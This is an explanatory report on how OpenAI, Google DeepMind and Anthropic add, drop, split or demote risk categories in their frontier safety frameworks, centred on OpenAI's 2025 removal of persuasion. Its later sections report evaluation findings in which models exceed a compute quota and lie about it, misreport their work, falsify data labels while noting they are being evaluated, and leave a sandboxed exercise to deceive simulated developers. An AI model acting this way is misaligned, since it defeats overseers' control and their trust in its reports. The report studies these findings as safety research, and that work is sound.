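# How risk categories are added to or dropped from frontier safety frameworks

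## What a tracked risk category is and what listing it triggers

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company names the severe harms that its most capable models could help cause, and sets out what it will do before a model can help cause them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI policy research institute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies wrote their policies voluntarily and have since revised them heavily. European and Californian rules now require some of the same work.

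Each framework centres on a short list of tracked risk categories. A category is an area of ability, such as biology or computer hacking, in which a strong enough model could open a route to mass harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk. Biased answers, invented facts and most everyday misuse fall well below these thresholds, and the companies deal with them under other policies.

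Most of the abilities on these lists are useful. A model that can explain why a cell culture keeps dying helps a vaccine laboratory but could also help a terrorist, so a framework cannot simply forbid the ability. It has to set the level of ability above which a model needs safeguards before release. When a company adds a category to the list, it starts the series of steps that sets this level.

### From category to release decision

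OpenAI's version of April 2025 lays the chain out in most detail, and biological weapons make the clearest example.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, which describes how a model's ability could lead to a specific harm. In its biological threat model, someone with basic technical training and no state backing wants to make and release a known biological agent. OpenAI divides the work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It fears that familiar kinds of attack would become more likely and more frequent if a chatbot supplied the skill that most would-be attackers lack.

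OpenAI derives capability thresholds from the threat model. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives such a novice meaningfully more help toward creating a known biological or chemical threat than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021 stays below the threshold, however alarming its answers look. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when it completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention.

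The next step is evaluation, which tests the model against the thresholds. OpenAI's testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because refusals in the public version would hide much of what the model can do. They also give it the best supporting software available, since a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. The tests cover sensitive information at each of the five stages, including how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, and whether the model can use outside tools, for instance to order materials over the internet. Most of these tests run automatically, with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI can add slower "deep dives", such as experiments in a real laboratory or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

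Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG considers both the results and how sound the tests were. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that a deep dive is needed to tell.

Crossing a threshold triggers safeguard requirements. At the High threshold in biology, OpenAI must protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could remove its protections. It must also guard against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. OpenAI describes three ways to argue that the safeguards against misuse are sufficient: the model refuses harmful requests and withstands "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a refusal), monitoring catches abusers in time, or only trusted users get access. A Safeguards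 Report lists the protections against each route to harm, gives evidence that they work, and estimates the remaining risk.

Finally, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The SAG makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also halt further development of the model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it judges that this will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival.

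Listing a category creates recurring work. OpenAI repeats this process for every frontier model it plans to release, for internal agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially extend what AI can do, and for major changes to an existing product, such as publishing its weights.

The Beta version of OpenAI's framework (2023) graded every category as "low", "medium", "high" or "critical", both before and after safeguards. A model could be released only if it scored medium or below in every category after safeguards, and developed further only if it scored high or below. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium grades and the grading after safeguards. A model that reaches High now stays there regardless of its safeguards, which the SAG judges separately. This leaves more room for disagreement about when the safeguards are good enough.

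Google follows the same steps under different names. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. A model reaches the biology CCL when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL so that testing gives warning before a model reaches it. If a model reaches a CCL, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept it before external release. Since April 2026, Google has also used Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and the risk that a model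 works against human control.

Listing a category at Anthropic still brings testing, planned safeguards and a public account of the risk, but no longer an unconditional promise to stop if safeguards fall short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve an existing package of protections, including classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Its recommendation for the industry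 is stricter, calling for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard in this category but does not guarantee it. It also declines to bind itself to the industry recommendations as a whole, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the release decision and approve a Risk Report every three to six months.

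### What an unlisted risk lacks

The duties apply only to the risk categories on the list. For any other risk, the framework doesn't require the company to test, sets no level of ability that counts as too high, and has no rule to hold back a release, whatever an occasional test might show. Google says it will deem a model that reaches none of its capability levels acceptable for further development and deployment. Because Google has written levels only for certain domains, a model with an alarming ability in another domain would still be deemed acceptable under this rule.

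When OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked list in April 2025, it dropped the limit that came with tracking. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company also stopped specifically evaluating models for persuasive ability, although its recent models had already reached the "medium" level in that category.

Companies do work on risks they have not listed. Google DeepMind (2024) listed only biological weapons in the first version of its framework, yet it was already testing models for chemical, radiological and nuclear abilities and regarded these as candidates for a later version. Such testing is voluntary, and the company can end it without amending its framework. A company can also hold a model back when no threshold requires it to. In April 2026, Anthropic added a clarification to its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever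 it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. He gave the general reason that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

A framework can also name a risk category without listing it as tracked. The useful test is whether the category has a threshold that triggers a consequence. OpenAI studies a second tier of Research Categories without setting High and Critical thresholds for them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) contained two written capability levels for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but Google labelled them illustrative and attached no criteria for accepting or refusing a model.

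### The lists by version

The table uses the companies' own names for the categories. "R&D" stands for research and development, which in these lists mainly means using AI to speed up AI research. The names for Google's version 2.0 come from Google DeepMind (2025), where "deceptive alignment" means the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

| Company and version | Date | Categories |
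|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta | December 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN; Persuasion; Model autonomy |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | Biological and Chemical; Cybersecurity; AI Self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | May 2024 | Autonomy; Biosecurity; Cybersecurity; Machine Learning R&D |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | February 2025 | CBRN; Cyber; Machine Learning R&D; Deceptive Alignment |
| Google, 3.0 | September 2025 | CBRN; Cyber; Harmful Manipulation; Machine Learning R&D; Misalignment (exploratory) |
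| Google, 3.1 | April 2026 | CBRN; Cyber; Harmful Manipulation; Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment |
| Anthropic, 1.0 | September 2023 | Included autonomy |
| Anthropic, 2.0 | October 2024 | CBRN; AI R&D |
| Anthropic, 2.2 | May 2025 | CBRN; AI R&D |
| Anthropic, 3.0 | February 2026 | Included novel chemical/biological weapons production; AI R&D |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | July 2026 | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production; Novel chemical/biological weapons production; Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; Automated R&D in key domains |

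The entries for Anthropic's versions 1.0 to 3.0 follow the company's version history, which mentions thresholds only where a later change affected them, so those rows may be incomplete. Biological weapons and the automation of AI research appear in some form in all the other rows, including the one for OpenAI's Beta, which counted AI research under model autonomy.

The newest versions appear to be version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* still showed 3.1 in late July 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the new legal requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework remains in place as the foundation. Anthropic has since changed its roadmap of safety goals, a companion document.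 Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 19 October the company retired a goal on internal testing because it had met it. This did not change the risk categories.

OpenAI's list is the most likely to change soon. In version 2 of its framework, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

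### Kinds of change

Companies alter their lists in six ways. The simplest are adding and dropping a category. Google added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. It dropped Autonomy between versions 1.0 and 2.0. That domain covered models that could acquire resources and run more copies of themselves on rented hardware, and no threshold in version 2.0 replaced it.

Demoting a risk means keeping it in the framework at a tier with weaker duties. OpenAI did this to nuclear and radiological weapons in April 2025, when it took them out of the tracked CBRN category and made them a Research Category. Splitting turns one category into several, which can end up on different tiers. OpenAI split Model autonomy into AI Self-improvement, which it still tracks, and two Research Categories, one for long stretches of unsupervised action and one for self-replication. Google instead merged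 two domains, misalignment and machine learning R&D, in version 3.1 of its framework. The combined domain has acceptance criteria, which misalignment alone had lacked.

A company can also move a risk to another policy, as OpenAI did with persuasion. OpenAI now handles that risk through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A company that moves a risk, rather than dropping it, says where the risk will be handled instead. Either way, the thresholds and the rule on release disappear from the framework.

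None of these six covers a change to a category's threshold that leaves its name the same, though such a change can matter as much. Google's Cyber domain had two levels in version 2.0, one of which covered cheap automated attacks on poorly defended organizations. Version 3.0 has a single level, for help with high-impact attacks. OpenAI made a similar change for biology. In 2023, a model counted as "high" if it enabled an expert to develop any new kind of biological threat. Since 2025, help for experts has counted only at Critical, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous.

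## OpenAI's removal of persuasion in April 2025

OpenAI's Beta framework of December 2023 had four risk categories. Version 2, published on 15 April 2025, removed persuasion entirely but kept at least part of each of the other three on the tracked list.

### How the Beta defined persuasion

In the Beta, OpenAI described persuasion as the risk that content from a model convinces people to change their beliefs or to act on them. The content could be static, like an article, or interactive, like a conversation. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort. OpenAI's examples are a one-to-one conversation with a grassroots campaigner and a highly polished podcast. OpenAI worried that a model that matched a given standard of human persuasion could produce as much of it as anyone wanted at almost no cost. It therefore graded models by the best human persuasion they could match.

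| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with an ordinary person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
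| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
| Critical | Strong enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The upper half of this scale is much vaguer than the lower half. A researcher can test for Medium by giving some readers an op-ed and others a model's article, then comparing how far their opinions move. High has no obvious test, since researchers can't run a controlled experiment on a country-wide change agent. OpenAI called its levels from Medium upward speculative and expected to refine them. The line between Medium and High mattered most, because OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after safeguards.

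The persuasion category also included OpenAI's tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. OpenAI presented the four categories together as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

### Tests and scores, 2024 to early 2025

OpenAI began by testing persuasion in experiments on people. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one study of text and one of voice. In the text study, participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked with a GPT-4o chatbot about selected political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, GPT-4o's text persuasion was marginally Medium risk.

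The voice study covered more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race and measured shifts in their hypothetical party preferences. Audio clips of GPT-4o moved opinion 78% as far as clips of a human speaker did, and conversations with it moved opinion 65% as far as conversations with a person. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, the effects had nearly disappeared, at 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low. GPT-4o also scored low in the three categories other than persuasion. Because a model's overall rating was that of its riskiest category, persuasion alone made GPT-4o medium risk.

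By early 2025 OpenAI was relying on tests that it could repeat quickly for each new model. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes four of them. The first draws on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had models write their own replies, and gathered 3,000 ratings from people who scored both kinds of reply from 1 to 5. A model's percentile is the probability that raters find a randomly chosen reply from it more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1 all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores well above the 95th.

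In the second test, raters saw two short political messages from different models and picked the more persuasive one. They preferred o1 to GPT-4o 53.3% of the time, and preferred the current GPT-4o to o3-mini. The test ranks models against each other and has no human baseline.

The other two tests are games between models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of GPT-4o, which has been told that it just received $100 and should treat the money rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each pair of models. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to steer GPT-4o into saying a secret codeword. The manipulating model wins only if GPT-4o says the word first and then, when told about the game, cannot guess the codeword.

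OpenAI used some of the same tests in later system cards. The *Deep Research System Card* covers an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, and a card dated 27 February gives results for GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest language model (OpenAI, 2025).

| Model | Persuasion grade | ChangeMyView | MakeMePay: payments obtained | MakeMeSay: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Medium | 80th–90th percentile | 79% (without safety mitigations) | 73% (without safety mitigations) |
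| Deep research | Medium | 80th–90th percentile | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Not among the listed tests | 57% | 72% |

It is unclear what these numbers measure. GPT-4.5 often got paid because it asked for only two or three dollars at a time. Deep research succeeded less often but took 21% of all the money on offer, more than GPT-4.5 did. Which model is the more dangerous manipulator depends on whether one cares about the number of victims or the size of the loss, and the Beta's levels don't specify which matters more. None of the four tests recorded whether anyone changed their mind. Raters judged how persuasive an argument looked, and the victims in the games were copies of GPT-4o.

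Converting test scores into risk levels also involved judgement. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), staff used "indicators" that mapped test results to possible risk levels, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed them before setting the final level. For deep research, OpenAI also considered factors that had little to do with persuasive skill, arguing that the system was slow, expensive and subject to tight usage limits, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose something else.

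OpenAI knew that the tests fell short, and wrote in the GPT-4.5 card that it was reconsidering its approach to better assess real-world persuasion. It said that real persuasion also depends on how someone personalizes the content, distributes it and presents it over time, and that the influence operations it had caught on its own platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. A single forum reply can't capture either of these. The card also lists safeguards for the category, including safety training on political persuasion tasks, dedicated monitoring and investigations of suspected influence operations. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework less than seven weeks after publishing the card.

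### The five criteria

The Beta had no formal test for membership of the list. In version 2, OpenAI introduced one, and a capability has to create a risk that meets all five criteria to become a Tracked Category:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm in this area.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
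- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, the bar that OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

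OpenAI acknowledges that these criteria draw in part on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which was published in February 2025 and also focuses on catastrophic outcomes.

OpenAI wrote only one sentence about how the criteria apply to persuasion, explaining that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The first half of that sentence suggests that severity was the reason. OpenAI did not name the criterion or criteria that persuasion failed, and published no assessment showing how it applied them.

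### An election campaign under the criteria

The following assessment is therefore reconstructed from the wording of the criteria, and OpenAI may have reasoned differently. The Beta gave an attempt to swing a national election as the reason for its High level. Suppose a small group with a modest budget uses a frontier model to hold personal conversations with voters in the last weeks before such an election. Ten million people will vote, and the leading candidate is ahead by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. Each voter who changes sides moves the gap by two votes, so the group needs slightly more than 50,000 converts. If one conversation in fifty succeeds, it needs about 2.5 million conversations.

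For the election result, the campaign meets OpenAI's first criterion, plausibility, which requires only an identifiable causal path. The model could persuade some voters to switch, and that could flip a close race. How well this would work in practice is less certain. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute found that persuasion worked best in sustained conversations dense with information, but left open whether people would choose to have such conversations outside a survey experiment. The hardest part may be getting 2.5 million voters to keep talking. The effects in OpenAI's voice study later vanished, which also suggests that the group would have to reach people within days of the vote.

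It also meets the novelty criterion, though narrowly. At ten minutes each, 2.5 million conversations come to more than 400,000 hours of talk, or about 2,600 canvassers working full time for four weeks. A large party could have managed that in 2021, but a handful of people with little money could not. That difference is enough because OpenAI's wording covers the kind of actor and the cost as well as the scale. The Beta justified tracking persuasion on the same grounds, that models make rare and expensive persuasion cheap.

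Whether persuasion meets the measurability criterion is arguable. OpenAI had been publishing persuasion scores since GPT-4o, so the ability can be measured in some sense, but the criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for *severe harm*. Results from a con-artist game against GPT-4o are weak evidence of how a country will vote. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune magazine, quotes an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI who also considered persuasion hard to evaluate before release. However, the study of 3,800 people shows that a company can measure shifts in real opinions. Biology tests are also proxies, since OpenAI asks a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure and does not observe a terrorist attempting it. The gap between test and harm is wider for persuasion, because an expert can check whether laboratory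 advice is correct, whereas the effect of a political message varies with the reader, the timing and what else the reader has heard.

The campaign meets the severity criterion only if indirect harm counts, because a manipulated election does not itself kill anyone or destroy wealth. The definition of severe harm covers only deaths, grave injuries and dollar losses, not the democratic outcomes that the Beta named in its reason for the High level. If indirect harm counts, the threshold is not especially hard to reach in a large country. A government that won office because of the campaign might start a war, or adopt a policy that cut the output of a $30 trillion economy by 1%, which would cause $300 billion of damage in a year.

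OpenAI accepted an indirect chain elsewhere in the same document, which weakens any objection that the chain from persuasion to severe harm runs through too many later decisions by other people to count as a threat model. To justify tracking AI Self-improvement, OpenAI cited a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That ability also leads to severe harm only through further events, which the company cannot specify. OpenAI may have good reasons for treating the two differently, such as the greater possible harm from runaway AI research, but it did not give them.

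The campaign fits the last criterion least well. Its effects build up over weeks, so they are not instantaneous, and an ordinary democracy has remedies. Platforms can close the accounts, journalists can expose the operation, courts can intervene, and voters can remove the winner at the next election. These remedies could fail if the winner uses the office to disable the courts and the press and to rig later elections. In a country where that is realistic, the campaign might count as irremediable.

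A risk stays off the list if it clearly fails one criterion, so OpenAI's conclusion is defensible for a campaign of this kind. It is harder to defend for the Beta's Critical level. The remedies just listed all depend on people who can recognize the harm and want to reverse it. A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest could talk those people out of reversing it, and might also persuade the staff who test it that it has no such ability. No model was close to this in April 2025, but OpenAI sets thresholds for abilities that no model has yet, such as the fully automated AI research in its Critical threshold for self-improvement. A judgement about a whole capability area should cover the highest risk level as well as the models available at the time.

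### The argument for societal solutions

OpenAI's second reason, alongside the criteria, was that many of the challenges around persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a technical standard for recording the origin of media, and to its support for bills in Florida and California on the provenance of AI content. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds that other company policies would cover persuasion from then on.

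This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign needs accounts, an audience and repetition, and a laboratory test of a model captures none of them. Social media companies, election authorities and reporters are better placed to notice thousands of accounts spreading the same message. OpenAI can monitor its own products for suspicious use after release, and the operations it had already caught suggest that this works at least some of the time.

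Provenance records, however, address only part of the problem. They help someone check whether a video of a politician is genuine, but do little for a voter in a long conversation with a chatbot, who may know it is a machine and still find it convincing. The developer also still needs to act even when society must act too. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI lists both halting development until adequate safeguards are specified and contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness. It could have paired a threshold for persuasion with work on provenance laws in the same way.

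Shyam Krishna, a research leader in AI policy at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI seemed to be shifting persuasion from a core risk to either a societal and regulatory issue or a matter for its existing rules on model development and use. He thought it was not yet clear how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive power was still contested.

### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism concerned timing. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. The scores partly support this concern. GPT-4o's text had only just reached Medium in 2024, and by February 2025 one new model after another was graded Medium. The next grade up, High, would have blocked a release.

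OpenAI's handling of biology counts against that reading. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have taken them to High. Biology was therefore much closer than persuasion to blocking a release, yet OpenAI kept it on the list. If the company had wanted to remove obstacles to upcoming releases, it would have had more reason to drop biology. Bogen's worry about the general pattern can still be right, because a company that writes its own criteria can always choose ones that exclude an inconvenient risk.

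Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI and founder of a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue, but he offered no evidence of that motive, and there is none in the published grades. Persuasion never rose above Medium in the cards for GPT-4o, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, so the category held none of them back. Removing it did, however, spare OpenAI from having to hold back a later, more persuasive model.

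Within weeks, a study supported Etzioni's point about growing power. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported in late May on *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, whose title states its main result. The newsletter listed superhuman persuasion among several once-abstract worries that had become real in production systems. The result mattered because OpenAI's own tests had found models better than most human writers on a forum but not clearly superhuman. It does not settle whether OpenAI should track persuasion, because that dispute is about harm. Goldman and Kahn noted that researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The anonymous researcher they quoted called persuasion more amorphous and ambivalent than weapons or hacking. Changing someone's mind often helps them, while helping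 someone build a pathogen is nearly always bad. That is a good argument against forbidding persuasive models but a weaker one against measuring them, since OpenAI tracks biology and cybersecurity precisely because abilities in those fields can be used for both good and harm.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes who works on AI ethics, objected on different grounds. She argued that OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, and to people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI can answer that the framework exists for disasters and that harm to individual users, though serious, belongs in other policies. It does mention continuing research on emotional well-being. But small harms add up, and the last criterion in effect favours dramatic events over slow ones of equal size. A widely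 used chatbot could gravely injure thousands of people one at a time. That would meet the number in the severe-harm definition but probably fail the last criterion, because nothing about it is sudden and each case looks preventable.

OpenAI's best general defence is that such a framework works only if its list of risk categories is short, because every category needs a threat model, tests for each major release, safeguards and senior attention. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) similarly argues that some risks warrant the unusual governance measures in these frameworks because their effects reach a large scale, a credible path leads to extreme harm, and the damage could be instantaneous or irreversible.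 The Forum is an industry body, so its support is not independent, but the argument is sound without that support, because a team that must run dozens of test suites before every release will probably run many of them badly.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and concludes that OpenAI gives low priority to evaluating 21 of the catalogue's 24 risk categories. The paper lists the development of lethal autonomous weapons and of high-yield explosives among the abilities that OpenAI does not ask its staff to evaluate. However, a general catalogue includes many risks that nobody would manage by halting the release of a model, and OpenAI deals with some of them elsewhere. The count also does not settle whether persuasion should be on a short list. The Beta's list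 was deliberately short too, and persuasion was one of its four categories. Keeping persuasion as a fourth category in 2025 would hardly have overwhelmed the testers, particularly as they already had the tests.

The short-list defence also fails to explain why persuasion did not become a Research Category. OpenAI created that tier for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, where it commits only to developing the threat model, improving the measurements, and sharing findings where feasible. In February, the company had said it was trying to do much the same for persuasion. Parts of the old category survive in this tier. Long-range Autonomy includes successful social engineering where an attack requires it, and Undermining Safeguards includes deception by the model against the people and systems that oversee it. Neither includes ordinary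 political persuasion or the manipulation of users.

OpenAI can bring persuasion back as a category if far more capable models make it necessary, but leaving it off both tiers makes that option less reassuring. OpenAI promises to review the Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learns significant new information, but someone has to produce that information. The Beta's lower grades, despite their faults, required staff to record each model's level, so a rise from Low to Medium was visible well before a model reached High. Without regular tests, OpenAI would have to rely on outside research or on signs of misuse after release. That may be enough for a risk that grows slowly and leaves traces, but the evidence would come too late for a model near the old Critical level.

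The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* severely criticized the company's safeguards and its record of keeping promises, but judged that dropping persuasion "seems right". It expressed not much concern about models changing people's views, which OpenAI had focused on, and some concern about manipulation and deception. The Beta had graded all of these together, so a model's grade didn't show whether it was good at writing a well-argued political essay or at conning someone out of their savings. OpenAI could have split the category, as it did with model autonomy, by dropping persuasion through argument and keeping a threshold for manipulation and deception. Google DeepMind made roughly this distinction five months later, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

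## What happened to persuasion at OpenAI after its removal

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, within a day of the removal. They were its first models under version 2 of the framework, and it published no persuasion results for them. OpenAI had said it would instead handle the risk through the Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These govern how models and customers behave, but none requires anyone to find out how persuasive a new model is.

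### System cards after April 2025

In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the three Tracked Categories. The card included no persuasion grade and no results from ChangeMyView, MakeMePay or MakeMeSay. In January, OpenAI had graded the smaller o3-mini Medium for persuasion. Outsiders cannot tell from the o3 card whether o3 would have scored higher.

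OpenAI did not break a promise by leaving the tests out, because in version 2 it commits to publishing capability results for each Tracked Category, and persuasion was no longer one. OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities". It may therefore still run persuasion tests internally, but it set no schedule for them and did not commit to publishing the results.

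The later flagship models follow the same pattern. OpenAI's last published persuasion grade appears to be the Medium it gave GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

| Model | Date of card | Categories graded under the framework | Related tests of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Biological and Chemical; Cybersecurity; AI Self-improvement | Refusal of extremist propaganda; deception |
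| GPT-5 | August 2025, with an addendum in October | The same three | Flattery; deception; emotional reliance (October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | The same three | Deception; emotional reliance |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a seven-point safety overview. The points cover hacking, jailbreaks, alignment, the monitoring of the model's reasoning, its conduct in workplaces and its treatment of teenagers, but not persuasion. OpenAI graded Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

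Unlike the old tests, the related ones measure how often a model declines forbidden requests. The o3 card, for example, includes 30 prompts that ask for extremist propaganda. The full o3 model answered all of them safely, and o4-mini correctly refused 28. These results don't show how convincing the propaganda would be if someone got round the refusal, or how convincing the same model is when it writes an ordinary op-ed, which it has no reason to refuse. OpenAI's tests in the Tracked Categories avoid this problem by using a version of the model that almost never refuses.

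Deception, which the Beta had counted under persuasion along with social engineering, has received more attention since 2025. OpenAI now examines it mainly as a question of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, studied o3 and o4-mini before release. In one scenario, it gave a model a quota of 100 computing credits, too few for the task, and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500, then told an administrator who asked that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought these models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through such scheming.

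By the time of Astra, there were more of these tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, misreported its work about four times as often as Astra did in coding tasks designed to tempt models. In a simulated research task set up by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment because Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting.

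The British AI Security Institute came closest to testing social engineering. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the exercise and acted maliciously in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 where they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive software developers and winning their trust with honest contributions so that they would accept malicious code. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra deceived no real person.

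These results cover how a model behaves when no one has asked it to deceive, whereas MakeMePay measured how well it could deceive on instruction. A model that is honest by default can still be very good at deceiving on request, so a good score on the newer tests provides little evidence about that ability.

### The Model Spec

The Model Spec affects persuasion through training, in which OpenAI's models work through many examples of how the Spec's principles apply in practice. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rule that mattered most for the old persuasion category, which is that a model should not facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views. Because the rule concerns targeted manipulation, a model may write persuasive political content for a broad audience but may not tailor it to exploit the characteristics of a particular person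 or group.

The line is sensible as a rule of conduct, since a ban on all political persuasion would stop a model from helping with a school debate or a letter to a newspaper. But it still allows the cheap mass production of good op-eds that had worried OpenAI in the Beta, because a request for one article doesn't show whether the user wants one or ten thousand.

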